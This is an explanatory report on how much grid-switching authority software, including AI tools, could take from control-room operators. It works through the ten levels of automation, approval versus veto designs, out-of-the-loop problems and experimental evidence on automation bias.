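# Levels of automation in power grid control: what they predict about delegating grid decisions to AI

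## What grid operators decide, and how fast

Levels of automation describe how far a computer, rather than a person, decides and acts. Human factors researchers drew up the scale in 1978, with ten levels ranging from a computer that gives no help to one that acts and ignores the human. The scale is relevant to the organisations that run high-voltage power grids because they face the question of who should have authority over grid actions that software can choose and carry out.

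Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, through a programme called the Genesis Mission. How much authority such tools could sensibly take over depends on what people in control rooms decide now and how long they have to decide it.

### Inside a control room

A transmission system operator is the organisation that runs a region's high-voltage grid. "Operator" alone means the person at the desk. A mid-sized control room may have a lead operator, a second operator and a shift supervisor, who face a wall-sized diagram of the network. The purpose of their work has changed little since the first networks. The G-PST Consortium's *Vision for the Control Room of the Future*, which six large system operators helped prepare, describes that purpose as keeping supply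 reliable and able to withstand disturbances.

Operators' backgrounds vary by country. In the United States, they generally come from line and substation crews, or from running reactors and power plants aboard naval vessels, according to *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024), a review from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes operators in France as highly trained engineers. Both papers describe operators as working in the same way. An experienced operator recognises a pattern from earlier cases, thinks of one plausible action, and checks it mentally and then in a simulator. The operator moves on to another action only if the first one fails. Optimisation software instead compares many options at once and ranks them, and Anderson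 and colleagues expect operators not to use any tool that does not fit their way of deciding.

A distribution control room manages the lower-voltage network between the transmission grid and the customer. Its operators were originally dispatchers who took customers' calls and passed paper tickets to line crews, and the crews planned and did the switching themselves. Radio, remote-controlled breakers and outage software have since moved much of that work to the control room. According to the Electric Power Research Institute's white paper *Distribution Operational Planning* (2022), a typical control room covers hundreds of substations and thousands of feeders, the lines that serve local areas. Operators get measurements from only selected points and infer much of the rest from experience. Transmission operators have fuller measurements, but the effects of their mistakes can spread across a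 region.

Transmission operators get most of their information from readings sent from the field over a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which also carries commands back. Even a small or mid-sized company collects thousands of readings every few seconds, including line flows, voltages and whether breakers are open or closed. Abnormal values set off alarms. Some readings are wrong or missing, so a program called a state estimator fits the available readings to a model of the network and calculates the voltages and flows that best match them.

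Contingency analysis starts from that estimate. A contingency is the loss of a component such as a line, a transformer or a generator. The software removes each component from the model in turn, recalculates the flows, and lists the cases where something would exceed its limit. It also tries certain double losses, such as two lines that hang from the same tower. For the grid of western North America, a single run can cover more than 9,000 cases.

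An error early in this chain, such as a model that shows an open breaker as closed, carries into every later result. Contingency analysis has its own weaknesses. It usually compares the grid before and after a loss of equipment and assumes the grid stays stable in between. It generally does not model the further disconnections that the first loss would cause. When the calculation for a case fails to produce an answer, the operator has to treat it as a possible voltage collapse, and usually phones an engineer to find out whether the problem is in the grid or the model.

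More data does not always help operators. *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* (Marot, Kelly and colleagues, 2022) reports that equipment upgrades have typically brought a vast increase in alarms, and that operators must link information from many separate applications themselves before they can consider any action.

### The N-1 rule

Contingency analysis mainly checks whether the grid meets the N-1 rule, which requires it to stay within its limits after the loss of any single major component. N stands for everything in service.

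Suppose two parallel lines join a group of power stations to a city. Each is rated for 1,000 megawatts (MW) and carries 600 MW. If lightning knocks out one line, its 600 MW shifts to the other, which then carries 1,200 MW, 200 MW above its rating. The overloaded line heats up and sags, and it may touch a tree and short-circuit, or protective equipment may disconnect it first. The grid therefore breaks the N-1 rule even while both lines are working and neither is overloaded. To satisfy the rule, the two lines together can carry no more than 1,000 MW, and the other 200 MW must take a different route or come from power stations nearer the city.

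Operators estimate in their heads the overload that a line failure would cause. In a training case that Anderson and colleagues describe, two lines each carry about 70% of their limit while a third is out of service. The operator adds 70 and 70 and expects that if one of the two lines fails, the other will be overloaded by 40%. The software calculates 34.8%. The estimate is close enough to show that action is needed, but such estimates become much harder in unusual conditions.

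Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the grid counts as in its normal state if it would stay within limits after any listed contingency, "taking into account the effect of the available remedial actions". A remedial action is any step that relieves an overload or a voltage problem. The limits may allow brief overloads that equipment can tolerate. So if the surviving line in the example can carry 1,200 MW for some minutes, and the operator has an action ready that would bring the flow below 1,000 MW in that time, the two lines may go on carrying 600 MW each. If no action would work fast enough, the operator has to reduce the flow in advance. A faster response can therefore allow the same lines to carry more power, which is an economic argument for letting software act.

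### Switching

Most current work on AI assistants for grids concerns one type of remedial action, switching, which means opening or closing breakers and disconnectors to change how lines and substations are connected. In an ordinary alternating-current network, power divides among all the available paths, with more of it taking the paths of lower impedance, the alternating-current counterpart of resistance. Operators cannot send power down a chosen line, but they can use switching to change which paths are available.

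Suppose the two-line example has a third, identical line that is open at one end. Closing it splits the 1,200 MW into 400 MW per line, and if any one line is lost, the other two carry 600 MW each. The grid now satisfies the N-1 rule without any power station changing its output. Opening a connection can also help. If a substation's incoming lines meet at two linked busbars (the heavy conductors that join circuits), separating the busbars can shift power from an overloaded line to one with spare capacity.

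Operators start with measures such as switching because these cost nothing in fuel or market payments. They change the output of power stations next, since this makes the system more expensive to run, and they cut off customers last. Marot and colleagues add that switching is quick, whereas starting a power station can take hours.

Before giving an order, the operator identifies the cause of the violation, works out possible steps and tests them against the current state of the grid. The operator then tests the same steps against other contingencies, because fixing one overload may create another elsewhere. In the North American procedure, the reliability coordinator, which oversees a whole region, must approve the plan before anyone operates a breaker. The operator then either sends a command over SCADA or telephones a field crew, who drive to the site and work the equipment by hand. When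 an order is spoken, the receiver repeats it and the sender confirms it.

These precautions matter because an operator who opened one of the two lines in the example by mistake would put 1,200 MW on the other, as the lightning did. Protective equipment could then automatically disconnect, or trip, the second line, pushing its load onto others that might also trip. Before transmission system operators change connections, the European Commission requires them to weigh the risk that the change will cause a failure or short circuit. Operators can also do harm by taking a step that seems obvious. Transformers have adjustable taps that raise or lower voltage, but using them to raise sagging voltage across a heavily loaded grid typically makes the instability worse and can cause a collapse, so most American utilities forbid it in their manuals.

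### From milliseconds to the day ahead

The fastest grid responses are automatic and happen before an operator has read the first alarm. Relays, which detect faults and trip breakers, work within microseconds to milliseconds, according to the industry site Energy Central. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, the spinning generators release some of their stored energy and slow down. Governors, which control each machine's speed, then raise its output. According to the engineering site EEPower, the generators have about 30 seconds to supply the extra power and must then hold it for at least 15 minutes.

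Human operators become involved on the scale of minutes. Restoring the frequency after a large disturbance often takes tens of minutes, whether an automatic controller or an operator directs the work, according to the National Academies. North American standards require an assessment of the grid every 30 minutes, but most companies run one every five, partly to leave time to fix a program if it fails. In Europe, contingency analysis must run at least every 15 minutes. When a violation threatens a whole interconnected region, North American operators usually have 15 minutes to end it, which is enough time to run a prepared procedure but very little to devise a new one. If nothing else works, they have to cut off customers.

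Further ahead, the work is planning. French operators have forecasts in five-minute steps for the next few hours, and day-ahead studies that suggest which actions to consider. Planners also use day-ahead contingency analysis to decide whether maintenance can go ahead. If taking a line out would cause an overload, they move the work to another time or change the generation schedule.

Grid operators handling a storm in Ohio in June 2022 made decisions across most of this range. Before the storm struck, the reliability coordinator issued a hot-weather alert and cancelled 22 planned maintenance outages. After winds of 80 to 90 miles an hour took out dozens of lines, operators studied combinations of five simultaneous losses and cut 500 MW of demand to prevent a cascade. Anderson and colleagues note that the two control rooms stayed on the phone throughout and compared line ratings and network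 configurations before each action.

Operators therefore have between a few minutes and a day to make most switching decisions. Marot and colleagues (2022) suggest that an operator's confirmation might be dropped when a fast response is required, possibly in some emergencies, or when an automated process keeps producing the expected outcome. The argument for dropping it in an emergency is that a line can overheat before an operator responds. A good record is a weaker reason, because a process can perform well for years without meeting the conditions in which it would fail.

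### Situation awareness and the loop

To use those minutes, an operator needs situation awareness, which means perceiving the system's current state, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. In the two-line example, perception is reading 600 MW on each line, comprehension is knowing that the pair cannot safely lose a line, and projection is foreseeing that if one line fails, the other will carry 1,200 MW. Situation awareness also includes knowing what other people are doing. A guideline from NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, advises operators to ask what colleagues have done, are doing and will do next.

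An operator is out of the loop when they have stopped following a task that automation performs, and so are slow to take it over again. Suppose software has handled the switching around the city for some weeks and then stops. The operator can still read 600 MW on each line, but may not know which breakers the software opened or why, and must work this out before it is safe to change anything.

Marot and colleagues, who work for the French transmission system operator RTE, also fear that persuasive recommendations could lead operators to rely on the software and gradually lose the detailed knowledge they now have of their part of the grid. When the software fails, the results could then be catastrophic. To prevent this, they recommend regular training and continued practice at solving problems by hand. They base the warning on the general literature about automation, not on measurements from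 grid control rooms.

Automation can arguably also protect awareness. Logging, reporting and managing work crews take up an operator's attention without revealing much about the state of the grid, and Marot and colleagues (2022) recommend automating these chores first. In *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) surveyed Nordic grid operators, who regarded automation as essential but worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills it will demand. Only 15 people answered, and the questionnaire recorded their attitudes, not how well they would take over from a machine.

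## The ten levels and the four stages of automation

The share of each decision that software takes over partly determines how far an operator drifts out of the loop. The ten-level scale describes that share and originated in work on underwater robots.

### From the seabed to the control room

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles, especially the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. Remote control was necessary because nobody then knew how to build a robot that could search the seabed or recover an object without help.

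They therefore looked for ways to gain some of the benefits of a fully independent machine without needing one. They proposed supervisory control, in which a person assigns a task to a machine and monitors it. They also proposed automating only part of a decision, and the levels described how large that part could be. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* presents the levels as a reply to the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

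Most people know the scale from the short version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which gave each level a single line and which later authors have mostly quoted. The original 1978 table filled three pages, as *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) points out. It had one column for what the human does and another for what the computer does, with arrows showing which step leads to which. The entries came from a small set of actions: requesting options, getting them, selecting one, approving it, starting it and telling the human about it. The short version mainly describes the computer's side and omits the original title, which limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step", meaning one decision rather than a whole job.

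The lowest levels changed too. At level 1 of the usual list, the computer offers no help. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) explains that in the 1978 version, the human does everything up to the point where the computer carries out the decision. An operator who works out a switching plan alone and sends it over SCADA fits the 1978 description better. PetroWiki, an encyclopaedia for petroleum engineers, has a list close to the older wording. At its level 2, the human asks the computer for options, whereas in the 2000 version the computer offers them without being asked.

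The change at level 6 matters more. In the 1978 version, the computer chooses an action and informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". In the 2000 version, the human gets "a restricted time to veto", which could be as short as ten seconds, so there is no longer a guarantee of enough time to object.

### One overload at ten levels

Suppose that at 14:00 a line rated at 1,000 MW carries 940 MW, and software forecasts 1,060 MW at 14:20. This forecast is the same at every level of automation. A nearby substation has a closed busbar coupler, the breaker that links two busbars. Opening it would shift 150 MW to another line and leave 910 MW on this one at 14:20, and the grid would still satisfy the N-1 rule. The operator has four other options: open a different breaker, change the output of either of two power stations, or cut off some customers.

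| Level | What the computer does | Who lists the options | Who chooses | Who executes | What the computer tells the operator about the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Operator | Operator | Operator | Nothing |
| 2 | Lists every option | Computer | Operator | Operator | All five options |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Computer | Operator | Operator | Two options: open the coupler or the other breaker |
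| 4 | Suggests one option | Computer | Operator, who may ignore the suggestion | Operator | A suggestion to open the coupler |
| 5 (approval level) | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Computer | Computer proposes, operator decides | Computer, after approval | The suggestion, with a request for approval |
| 6 (veto level) | Acts after a set time unless the operator stops it | Computer | Computer, unless the operator objects | Computer, at 14:10 | That the coupler will open at 14:10 |
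| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Computer | Computer | Computer | That the coupler has opened |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Computer | Computer | Computer | Nothing, unless the operator asks |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to report | Computer | Computer | Computer | Possibly nothing, even if the operator would want to know |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the operator | Computer | Computer | Computer | Nothing |

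The steps between levels differ in kind. From level 2 to level 4, the operator sees fewer options at each level. At level 5 the computer takes over execution, and at level 6 it no longer needs the operator's agreement. From level 7 upwards, the computer opens the coupler without consulting the operator, and the levels differ mainly in what it tells the operator about the action.

Even at level 10, a grid operator would see on the SCADA display that the coupler was open. The operator might not know why it had been opened, or whether it was safe to close it again.

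### When silence means consent

At the approval level and the veto level, the operator can receive the same suggestion at the same time, with the same information for checking it. If the operator does not answer, the coupler stays closed at the approval level, where silence counts as refusal, but opens at the veto level, where silence counts as consent.

Suppose the message arrives and the operator spends the next half hour on the phone about a fault elsewhere. If the suggestion is sound, the veto level prevents the overload because the software acts without waiting for an answer. At the approval level, the software waits and the overload happens. But suppose the software's model shows a line as in service when a maintenance crew has taken it out, so that opening the coupler would overload a third line. The approval level leaves the operator with only the original problem, while the veto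 level adds the overload on the third line. Choosing between the levels requires estimating how often the software is wrong, how often the operator fails to answer, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Silence is also ambiguous. The operator may agree, have missed the message, still be checking it, or be sitting at a console that has lost its connection. A veto system acts in all of these cases. Its designers could start the veto period only when the operator acknowledges the message, but then an absent operator would block the action again, and the veto level would lose much of its advantage.

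The length of the window determines how much checking the operator can do. With contingency analysis every five minutes, the eight minutes from 14:02 to 14:10 would normally include a new run, but a two-minute window might not. If a reliability coordinator must also approve the plan, the designers would have to decide whose silence counts as approval. The operator also needs a reliable way to object. Johnson and colleagues note that the 1978 table has no "stop" among its actions, although level 6 plainly requires one.

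A system can give the user a limited time to respond and still require approval before it acts. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), which covers software that shares data analysis with its user, describes a program that sorts documents into topics. The program proposes merging or splitting groups of documents and gives the user some time to accept or decline. It makes the change when the user clicks "accept", so the user is approving the change rather than choosing whether to veto it.

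Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of Automation"), argues that the scale lacked an important level between the veto at level 6 and the report after the event at level 7, and adds it as level 6.5. In the coupler example, software at this level might announce the switching just as it begins. The operator could not prevent it but would not be surprised to discover it later.

### Four stages of work

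The ten levels concern choosing an action and carrying it out, but much control-room software does neither. A state estimator, for example, can run without human help yet have no control over breakers. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided the work into four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, action selection and action implementation. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

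An advisory assistant for the coupler example might have this profile:

| Stage | Work in the example | Extent of automation | What remains for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Collecting flows, voltages and breaker positions | High: SCADA gathers readings every few seconds | Phoning a field crew if a reading looks wrong |
| Information analysis | Estimating the grid's state and forecasting 1,060 MW | High: the programs run unprompted | Judging whether the forecast is plausible |
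| Action selection | Finding the options and deciding to open the coupler | Medium: level 4, a single suggestion | Accepting the suggestion or choosing another action |
| Action implementation | Opening the coupler | Low: the operator gives the command | Sending the command and checking the result |

Calling this assistant "level 4" would describe only one row. The operator decides freely, but uses information that software has collected and analysed. If the grid model is wrong, it may produce both a bad suggestion and a study that appears to confirm it. A human decision at the third stage is a weaker safeguard when the person cannot independently check the first two.

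The profile also makes it easier to see which stages change when the level changes. If the assistant sends the command once the operator approves, it has reached the approval level, and only action implementation has changed. If it sends the command unless the operator objects, action selection has changed as well.

To compare whole systems, researchers combine levels and stages into a degree of automation, which is greater when the level is higher or the stage is later. Letting the advisory assistant open the coupler therefore raises its degree of automation, even though its analysis stays the same. Some comparisons remain unclear, such as between a system that analyses everything but suggests nothing and one that analyses little but can open a few breakers.

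### Choosing a level

Parasuraman and colleagues intended the model to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. The designer picks a stage and a provisional level, then asks how well people would perform with that design. The primary criteria are mental workload, situation awareness, complacency (checking automation less than its reliability warrants) and loss of skill. If the design does badly on these, the designer picks a different level. The designer then considers secondary criteria, such as the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action, and revises the design again if necessary.

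Suppose a designer first proposes the veto level for all switching. In a quiet hour, this might reduce the operator's workload, because reading a suggestion takes less effort than working one out. In a storm, 20 suggestions might arrive together, each with an eight-minute limit for a veto. The operator would have an average of 24 seconds to check each.

An operator who let the veto time run out on several decisions could lose situation awareness and begin the next one with an outdated picture of the grid. The operator could become complacent, because letting the time run out may seem reasonable after several hundred sound suggestions. An operator who only reviews plans also gets little practice at making them. These are expectations that laboratory experiments can test, but they would give the designer reason to fall back to the approval level.

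The secondary criteria might then justify an exception. If the software makes 1,000 suggestions a year and 99% are sound, ten are unsound. Ten unnecessary changes to power station output would cost money, but one wrong switching action on a heavily loaded grid could start a cascade. The designer might allow the veto level only for couplers that engineers have studied in advance and that the operator can safely close again. The designer then has to test the design against the primary criteria again, because the operator now has to remember which couplers open without approval.

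The order of the criteria matters. Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation changes people's work and can create new demands for coordination, so a reliable program may still be a poor addition to a control room. But the criteria have no common unit, so two careful designers could agree that the veto level reduces workload and harms awareness, yet still disagree about adopting it.

Another approach is to set some limits in advance. The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of the US aviation regulator's 2003 design standard, requires that automation never remove the user from command. It also forbids relying on automation so heavily that people can no longer recover safely from an emergency. Its guidance is that software should block a user's action with no option to override only when the user has too little time to decide. An overload forecast 20 minutes ahead would rarely meet that condition.

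### What a division of labour leaves out

Johnson and colleagues object that levels describe how a person and a machine divide the work but not how they depend on each other. They direct this criticism mainly at the short list, which they think lost much of the original's detail.

First, they doubt that the levels are in a real order. Each level is supposed to give the computer more power than the one below, yet a computer that filters the options may have more influence than one that chooses among options the human can see. Suppose software at level 3 shows the operator only the two changes in power station output. The operator makes the final choice without learning that opening the coupler would have cost nothing. At level 6, with all five options on the screen, the operator could notice a bad choice by the computer and stop it. The operator can therefore have less control at level 3 than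 at level 6.

Johnson and colleagues also think that researchers stretched the scale from a single step to entire jobs. They point out that almost any machine is fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. Software that opens a coupler without the operator's approval has a high level for that step, but the level does not indicate how the software and the operator would coordinate the step during a storm with repairs, other switching and the decision to close the coupler again. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected".

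As an alternative, Johnson and colleagues recommend listing what the person and the computer need from each other. In their example, a modified level 6, the person needs to know the options, the reasoning behind a choice and the computer's confidence in it. The computer needs the person's preferences and approval, and any constraints on the activity. For the coupler, the operator would want the forecast's margin of error, and the software would need data on whether a crew was working at the substation.

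Some of this help is optional. Software can open a coupler without warning the operator that the forecast has become less certain, but the warning would still be useful. Johnson and colleagues call such help soft interdependence, and say they have observed that it distinguishes great teams from good ones.

The list can also show what humans lose when a system changes. If the computer no longer waits for a human request before choosing an action, the human loses a means of directing it and may no longer see the options. Neither loss is visible from the higher level number. Johnson and colleagues do not think the four stages solve this problem, because separating kinds of work does not explain how they depend on one another. Their article gives good reasons to specify more than a level, but it offers a worked example and no experiment, so it does not show that their method leads to safer systems.

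### High automation with high control

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) replaces the single scale with two, one for automation and one for human control, because more automation need not mean less control. He argues that designers should often aim high on both. Surgical robots, for example, are highly automated and let surgeons make more precise cuts. Some devices, such as airbags and pacemakers, need high automation with little human control because they must act before a person could. The same is true of protective relays on the grid.

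The objection has force in the coupler example, which allows more time. One assistant at the approval level could display a suggestion with a "yes" and a "no" button. Another could let the operator set a lower limit for the line, exclude a substation where a crew is working, compare the predicted flows and reverse the action afterwards. The second assistant does more of the calculation and also gives the operator more control, but both are at level 5.

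However, two scales do not determine who prevails in a particular decision. The designers still have to choose whether the assistant needs the operator's approval to open the coupler or may open it unless the operator vetoes. If the operator has not answered by 14:10, the coupler stays closed under approval and opens under veto, whatever other controls the assistant offers.

Shneiderman also argues that the levels, even with the four stages added, imply that full automation is the goal. The original works give reasons to doubt this. Sheridan and Verplank expected that as computers improved, the need for good interaction between people and computers would "increase, not diminish". The procedure of Parasuraman and colleagues can lead a designer to lower the level of automation as well as raise it. The critics also disagree about what should replace the levels. Johnson and colleagues want machines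 to be better team players, whereas Shneiderman denies that computers are teammates and wants them to support people's work.

### Description or prediction

Sheridan defends the levels as a description. Critics have complained that they give no guidance for designing systems, and *Modeling Human–System Interaction* answers that the 1978 report was never meant to provide any. In a later journal issue on the subject, excerpted in EE World's *researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Sheridan doubts that dividing work between people and automation can become a science. He expects designers of large systems to keep relying mostly on experience, art and trial and error.

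The 2025 scoping review still uses the levels descriptively, to sort software, although it found only five of the ten in use. At the highest of those five, the system acts and then informs the human.

*Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) offers a more ambitious defence of the 2000 model, which Wickens helped develop. It responds to David Kaber, a human factors researcher who had questioned the model's usefulness in design. Wickens argues that the model of trade-offs built on the degree of automation can meet some of Kaber's concerns if researchers simplify it in some ways and elaborate it in others. The central prediction of this trade-off model, known as the routine-failure trade-off, is that more automation improves normal performance but worsens performance when the automation fails.

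Jamieson and Skraaning largely agree with Kaber. They suspect that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they want researchers to study real operating environments instead of artificial tasks. If they are right, Sheridan's defence can still hold, because a set of terms can be useful without predicting anything. Wickens's defence would fail, because a designer who chooses the approval level to protect operators against a software failure is relying on the prediction.

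## What the levels predict, and the laboratory experiments

The routine-failure trade-off comes from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which argued that automating a factory or chemical plant can add to the problems people have in running it, because automation leaves them the hardest tasks and removes the practice they need to do them.

### Harder tasks with less practice

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. They usually include watching the automation and taking over when it fails. A takeover tends to happen when the process is already behaving oddly, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has had less practice than someone who controls the process every day.

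Bainbridge described several ways operators lose ability. Physical skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct. That operator then cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the correction was clumsy. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it.

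Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A grid operator who takes over from failed switching software ten minutes before an overload has less time.

Monitoring the automation is no easier. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem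 acceptable.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or else having them practice on a simulator. But a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. The most successful automation may require the most spending on training, because operators rarely have to step in. Bainbridge also reported a concern that early automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would not have.

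This reasoning, backed by scattered studies, did not show how the losses grow as a computer takes on more of the work, which the trade-off is meant to predict.

### Four predictions

The trade-off predicts four effects as the degree of automation rises:

- Routine performance improves.
- Performance after the automation fails gets worse.
- The operator's workload falls.
- The operator's situation awareness falls.

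Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher a tree is, the farther it falls. The predictions about workload and awareness help explain the prediction about failure. Automation frees some of the operator's attention for other tasks, and an operator who turns to those tasks knows less about the automated task when it goes wrong. An operator who instead used that attention to watch the grid more closely might avoid this loss of awareness.

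Automation does not always reduce workload, either. Bainbridge cited an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

The shape of the trade-off matters to a designer as much as its direction. If performance after a failure stayed level up to some degree of automation and then dropped, the designer could automate up to that point with little loss. If it declined steadily, every gain in normal operation would come with worse performance after a failure.

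### Early experiments on levels

Endsley and Kiris tested part of this in 1995, using a navigation task and an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialised field. When the expert system failed, people took longer to make decisions, and this delay was associated with low situation awareness. Their awareness also depended on how much control they had kept. Asking for people's consent did not keep them ready to take over. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that the slowdown was greatest in the group using a "consensual" system, which they compare to an aid that acts once the user confirms, as at the approval level.

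Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, compared ten ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. Their levels differ from Sheridan and Verplank's. Each level assigns each of four functions (monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it) to the person, the computer or both. At level 3, the person makes a plan and puts the tasks in a queue, and the computer carries them out. At level 9, the person's only function is monitoring, which the computer shares.

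Thirty university students played a game in which boxes of different colours and sizes moved towards the centre of a screen. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the centre, and there were too many to eliminate them all. Each student completed four ten-minute trials. Two included simulated failures, in which the student had to take over for a minute at a time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the game at random moments and asked questions to test the student's situation awareness.

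Students dealt with the most boxes when the computer helped only with implementation. They performed worse when the person and the computer generated options together. But students who had used the help with implementation to queue boxes in advance took longer to recover from a failure, and then dealt with fewer boxes by hand. Kaber and Endsley think these students were concentrating on future tasks and ignoring the present state of the game.

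The results for awareness contradicted the prediction. Students understood the state of their tasks better at levels where the computer made the selection or shared in it, including full automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), which appears to be a fuller account of the same experiment, adds that workload was also lower when the computer selected. People with less to decide may have more time to monitor their tasks. This explanation is plausible because the game was so busy, but a grid operator on a quiet night already has plenty of time.

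### A simulated life-support system

Manzey and colleagues used a task closer to control room work. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system that controlled a space capsule's oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. The system ran by itself until a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve. The student then had to find the cause, order the right repair and keep the affected system stable for the minute the repair took. Meanwhile, the student had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random.

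The students worked in four groups of 14. The first had no aid. The second had an aid that diagnosed each fault, and the third had an aid that also listed the necessary actions. The fourth group's aid also carried out the actions once the student confirmed them, so it worked at the approval level.

Everyone worked by hand for the first of five 40-minute blocks. Three groups then had their aids for three blocks and went back to working by hand for the last. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. The researchers had told the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check every diagnosis.

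| What the aid did | Average time to order the correct repair | Average time oxygen was out of range | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed the fault | 28.3 seconds | 142.5 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosed it and listed actions | 28.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosed it and acted after confirmation | 20.9 seconds | 103.1 seconds | 5 of 14 |

The two time columns cover the blocks in which the aid worked correctly and support the prediction about routine performance. Students using any of the aids got almost every diagnosis right, compared with 91% for those working by hand. Workload fell most for the group whose aid acted. All three aids gave the same diagnoses, but that group also ordered repairs sooner because its members spent less time checking.

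The return to manual work gave weaker support for the prediction about failure. Students in all three groups diagnosed faults faster than at the start. But those whose aid had carried out the actions had become slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level stable by hand, while the other two groups had improved with practice. The students had used the aid for only two hours, so the experiment cannot show what happens to skills that people leave unused for months.

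When the diagnosis was wrong, 18 of the 42 students with aids followed it, whereas 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly. The differences between the three aids were not statistically significant, so letting students choose and carry out the actions themselves gave no detectable protection against a bad diagnosis.

### Complacency and automation bias

Following the wrong diagnosis is an example of automation bias, which means following wrong automated advice or missing a problem because the automation did not report it. Complacency, or checking too little, can lead to automation bias, but a person who checks everything can still follow bad advice.

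Researchers cannot infer complacency from a missed failure, since someone who checks a sensible amount will still miss some. Manzey and colleagues therefore worked out in advance which readings a student needed to confirm each diagnosis. On average, the students looked at 93.5% of them. They checked less when a fault was complicated, and the group whose aid acted was the most likely to skip the extra tests those faults required.

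Incomplete checking explained only some of the errors. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, seven had skipped at least one necessary reading. The other 11 had looked at all of them, and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it did not slow down. Manzey and colleagues suspect that many of the students who missed it looked at the readings without taking them in, much as Bainbridge had described people doing when they fill in a log.

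In a second experiment with 88 students, they stopped the simulation after the decision and asked what each person had checked and seen. They concluded that people follow wrong advice because they check too little, look without paying attention, or notice the contradiction and dismiss it. A record of which displays an operator opened before approving a switching action would reveal only the first of these causes.

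In earlier experiments with the same simulation, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Those who had never seen the aid fail checked it less, and Manzey and colleagues found that a failure affected people more strongly than a run of correct advice. Trainers therefore have a reason to include some wrong suggestions in simulator practice.

Researchers disagree about whether automation bias grows with the degree of automation. Manzey and colleagues cite a test of military command decisions in which wrong advice did the most harm when the aid recommended one specific option. They found no such difference in their own experiment.

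Another cited experiment used nearly the same life-support task to compare an aid that recommended actions with one that acted unless the user vetoed it. People with the veto aid spent longer checking the diagnoses and coped better when the aid failed completely. This is the opposite of what the trade-off predicts, but the comparison was confounded. The veto aid always waited a fixed time before acting, so its users gained nothing by agreeing quickly, and practice also affected the results.

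### The 2014 meta-analysis

Individual experiments gave conflicting results. A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 of them, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original articles gave effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by outcome, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties.

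They then calculated Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of conditions and runs from +1, when the two rankings agree completely, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. If performance after a failure is worse at each higher degree of automation, tau is −1. The averages all had the predicted sign:

| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p-value |
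|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after return to manual control | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The p-value is the probability of an average at least this far from zero if there were no real effect. These tests are one-tailed, so they count only results in the predicted direction. Counting results in both directions, as a two-tailed test does, would roughly double the p-values and leave only routine performance below the usual 0.05 threshold. The evidence that automation helps when it works is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its drawbacks.

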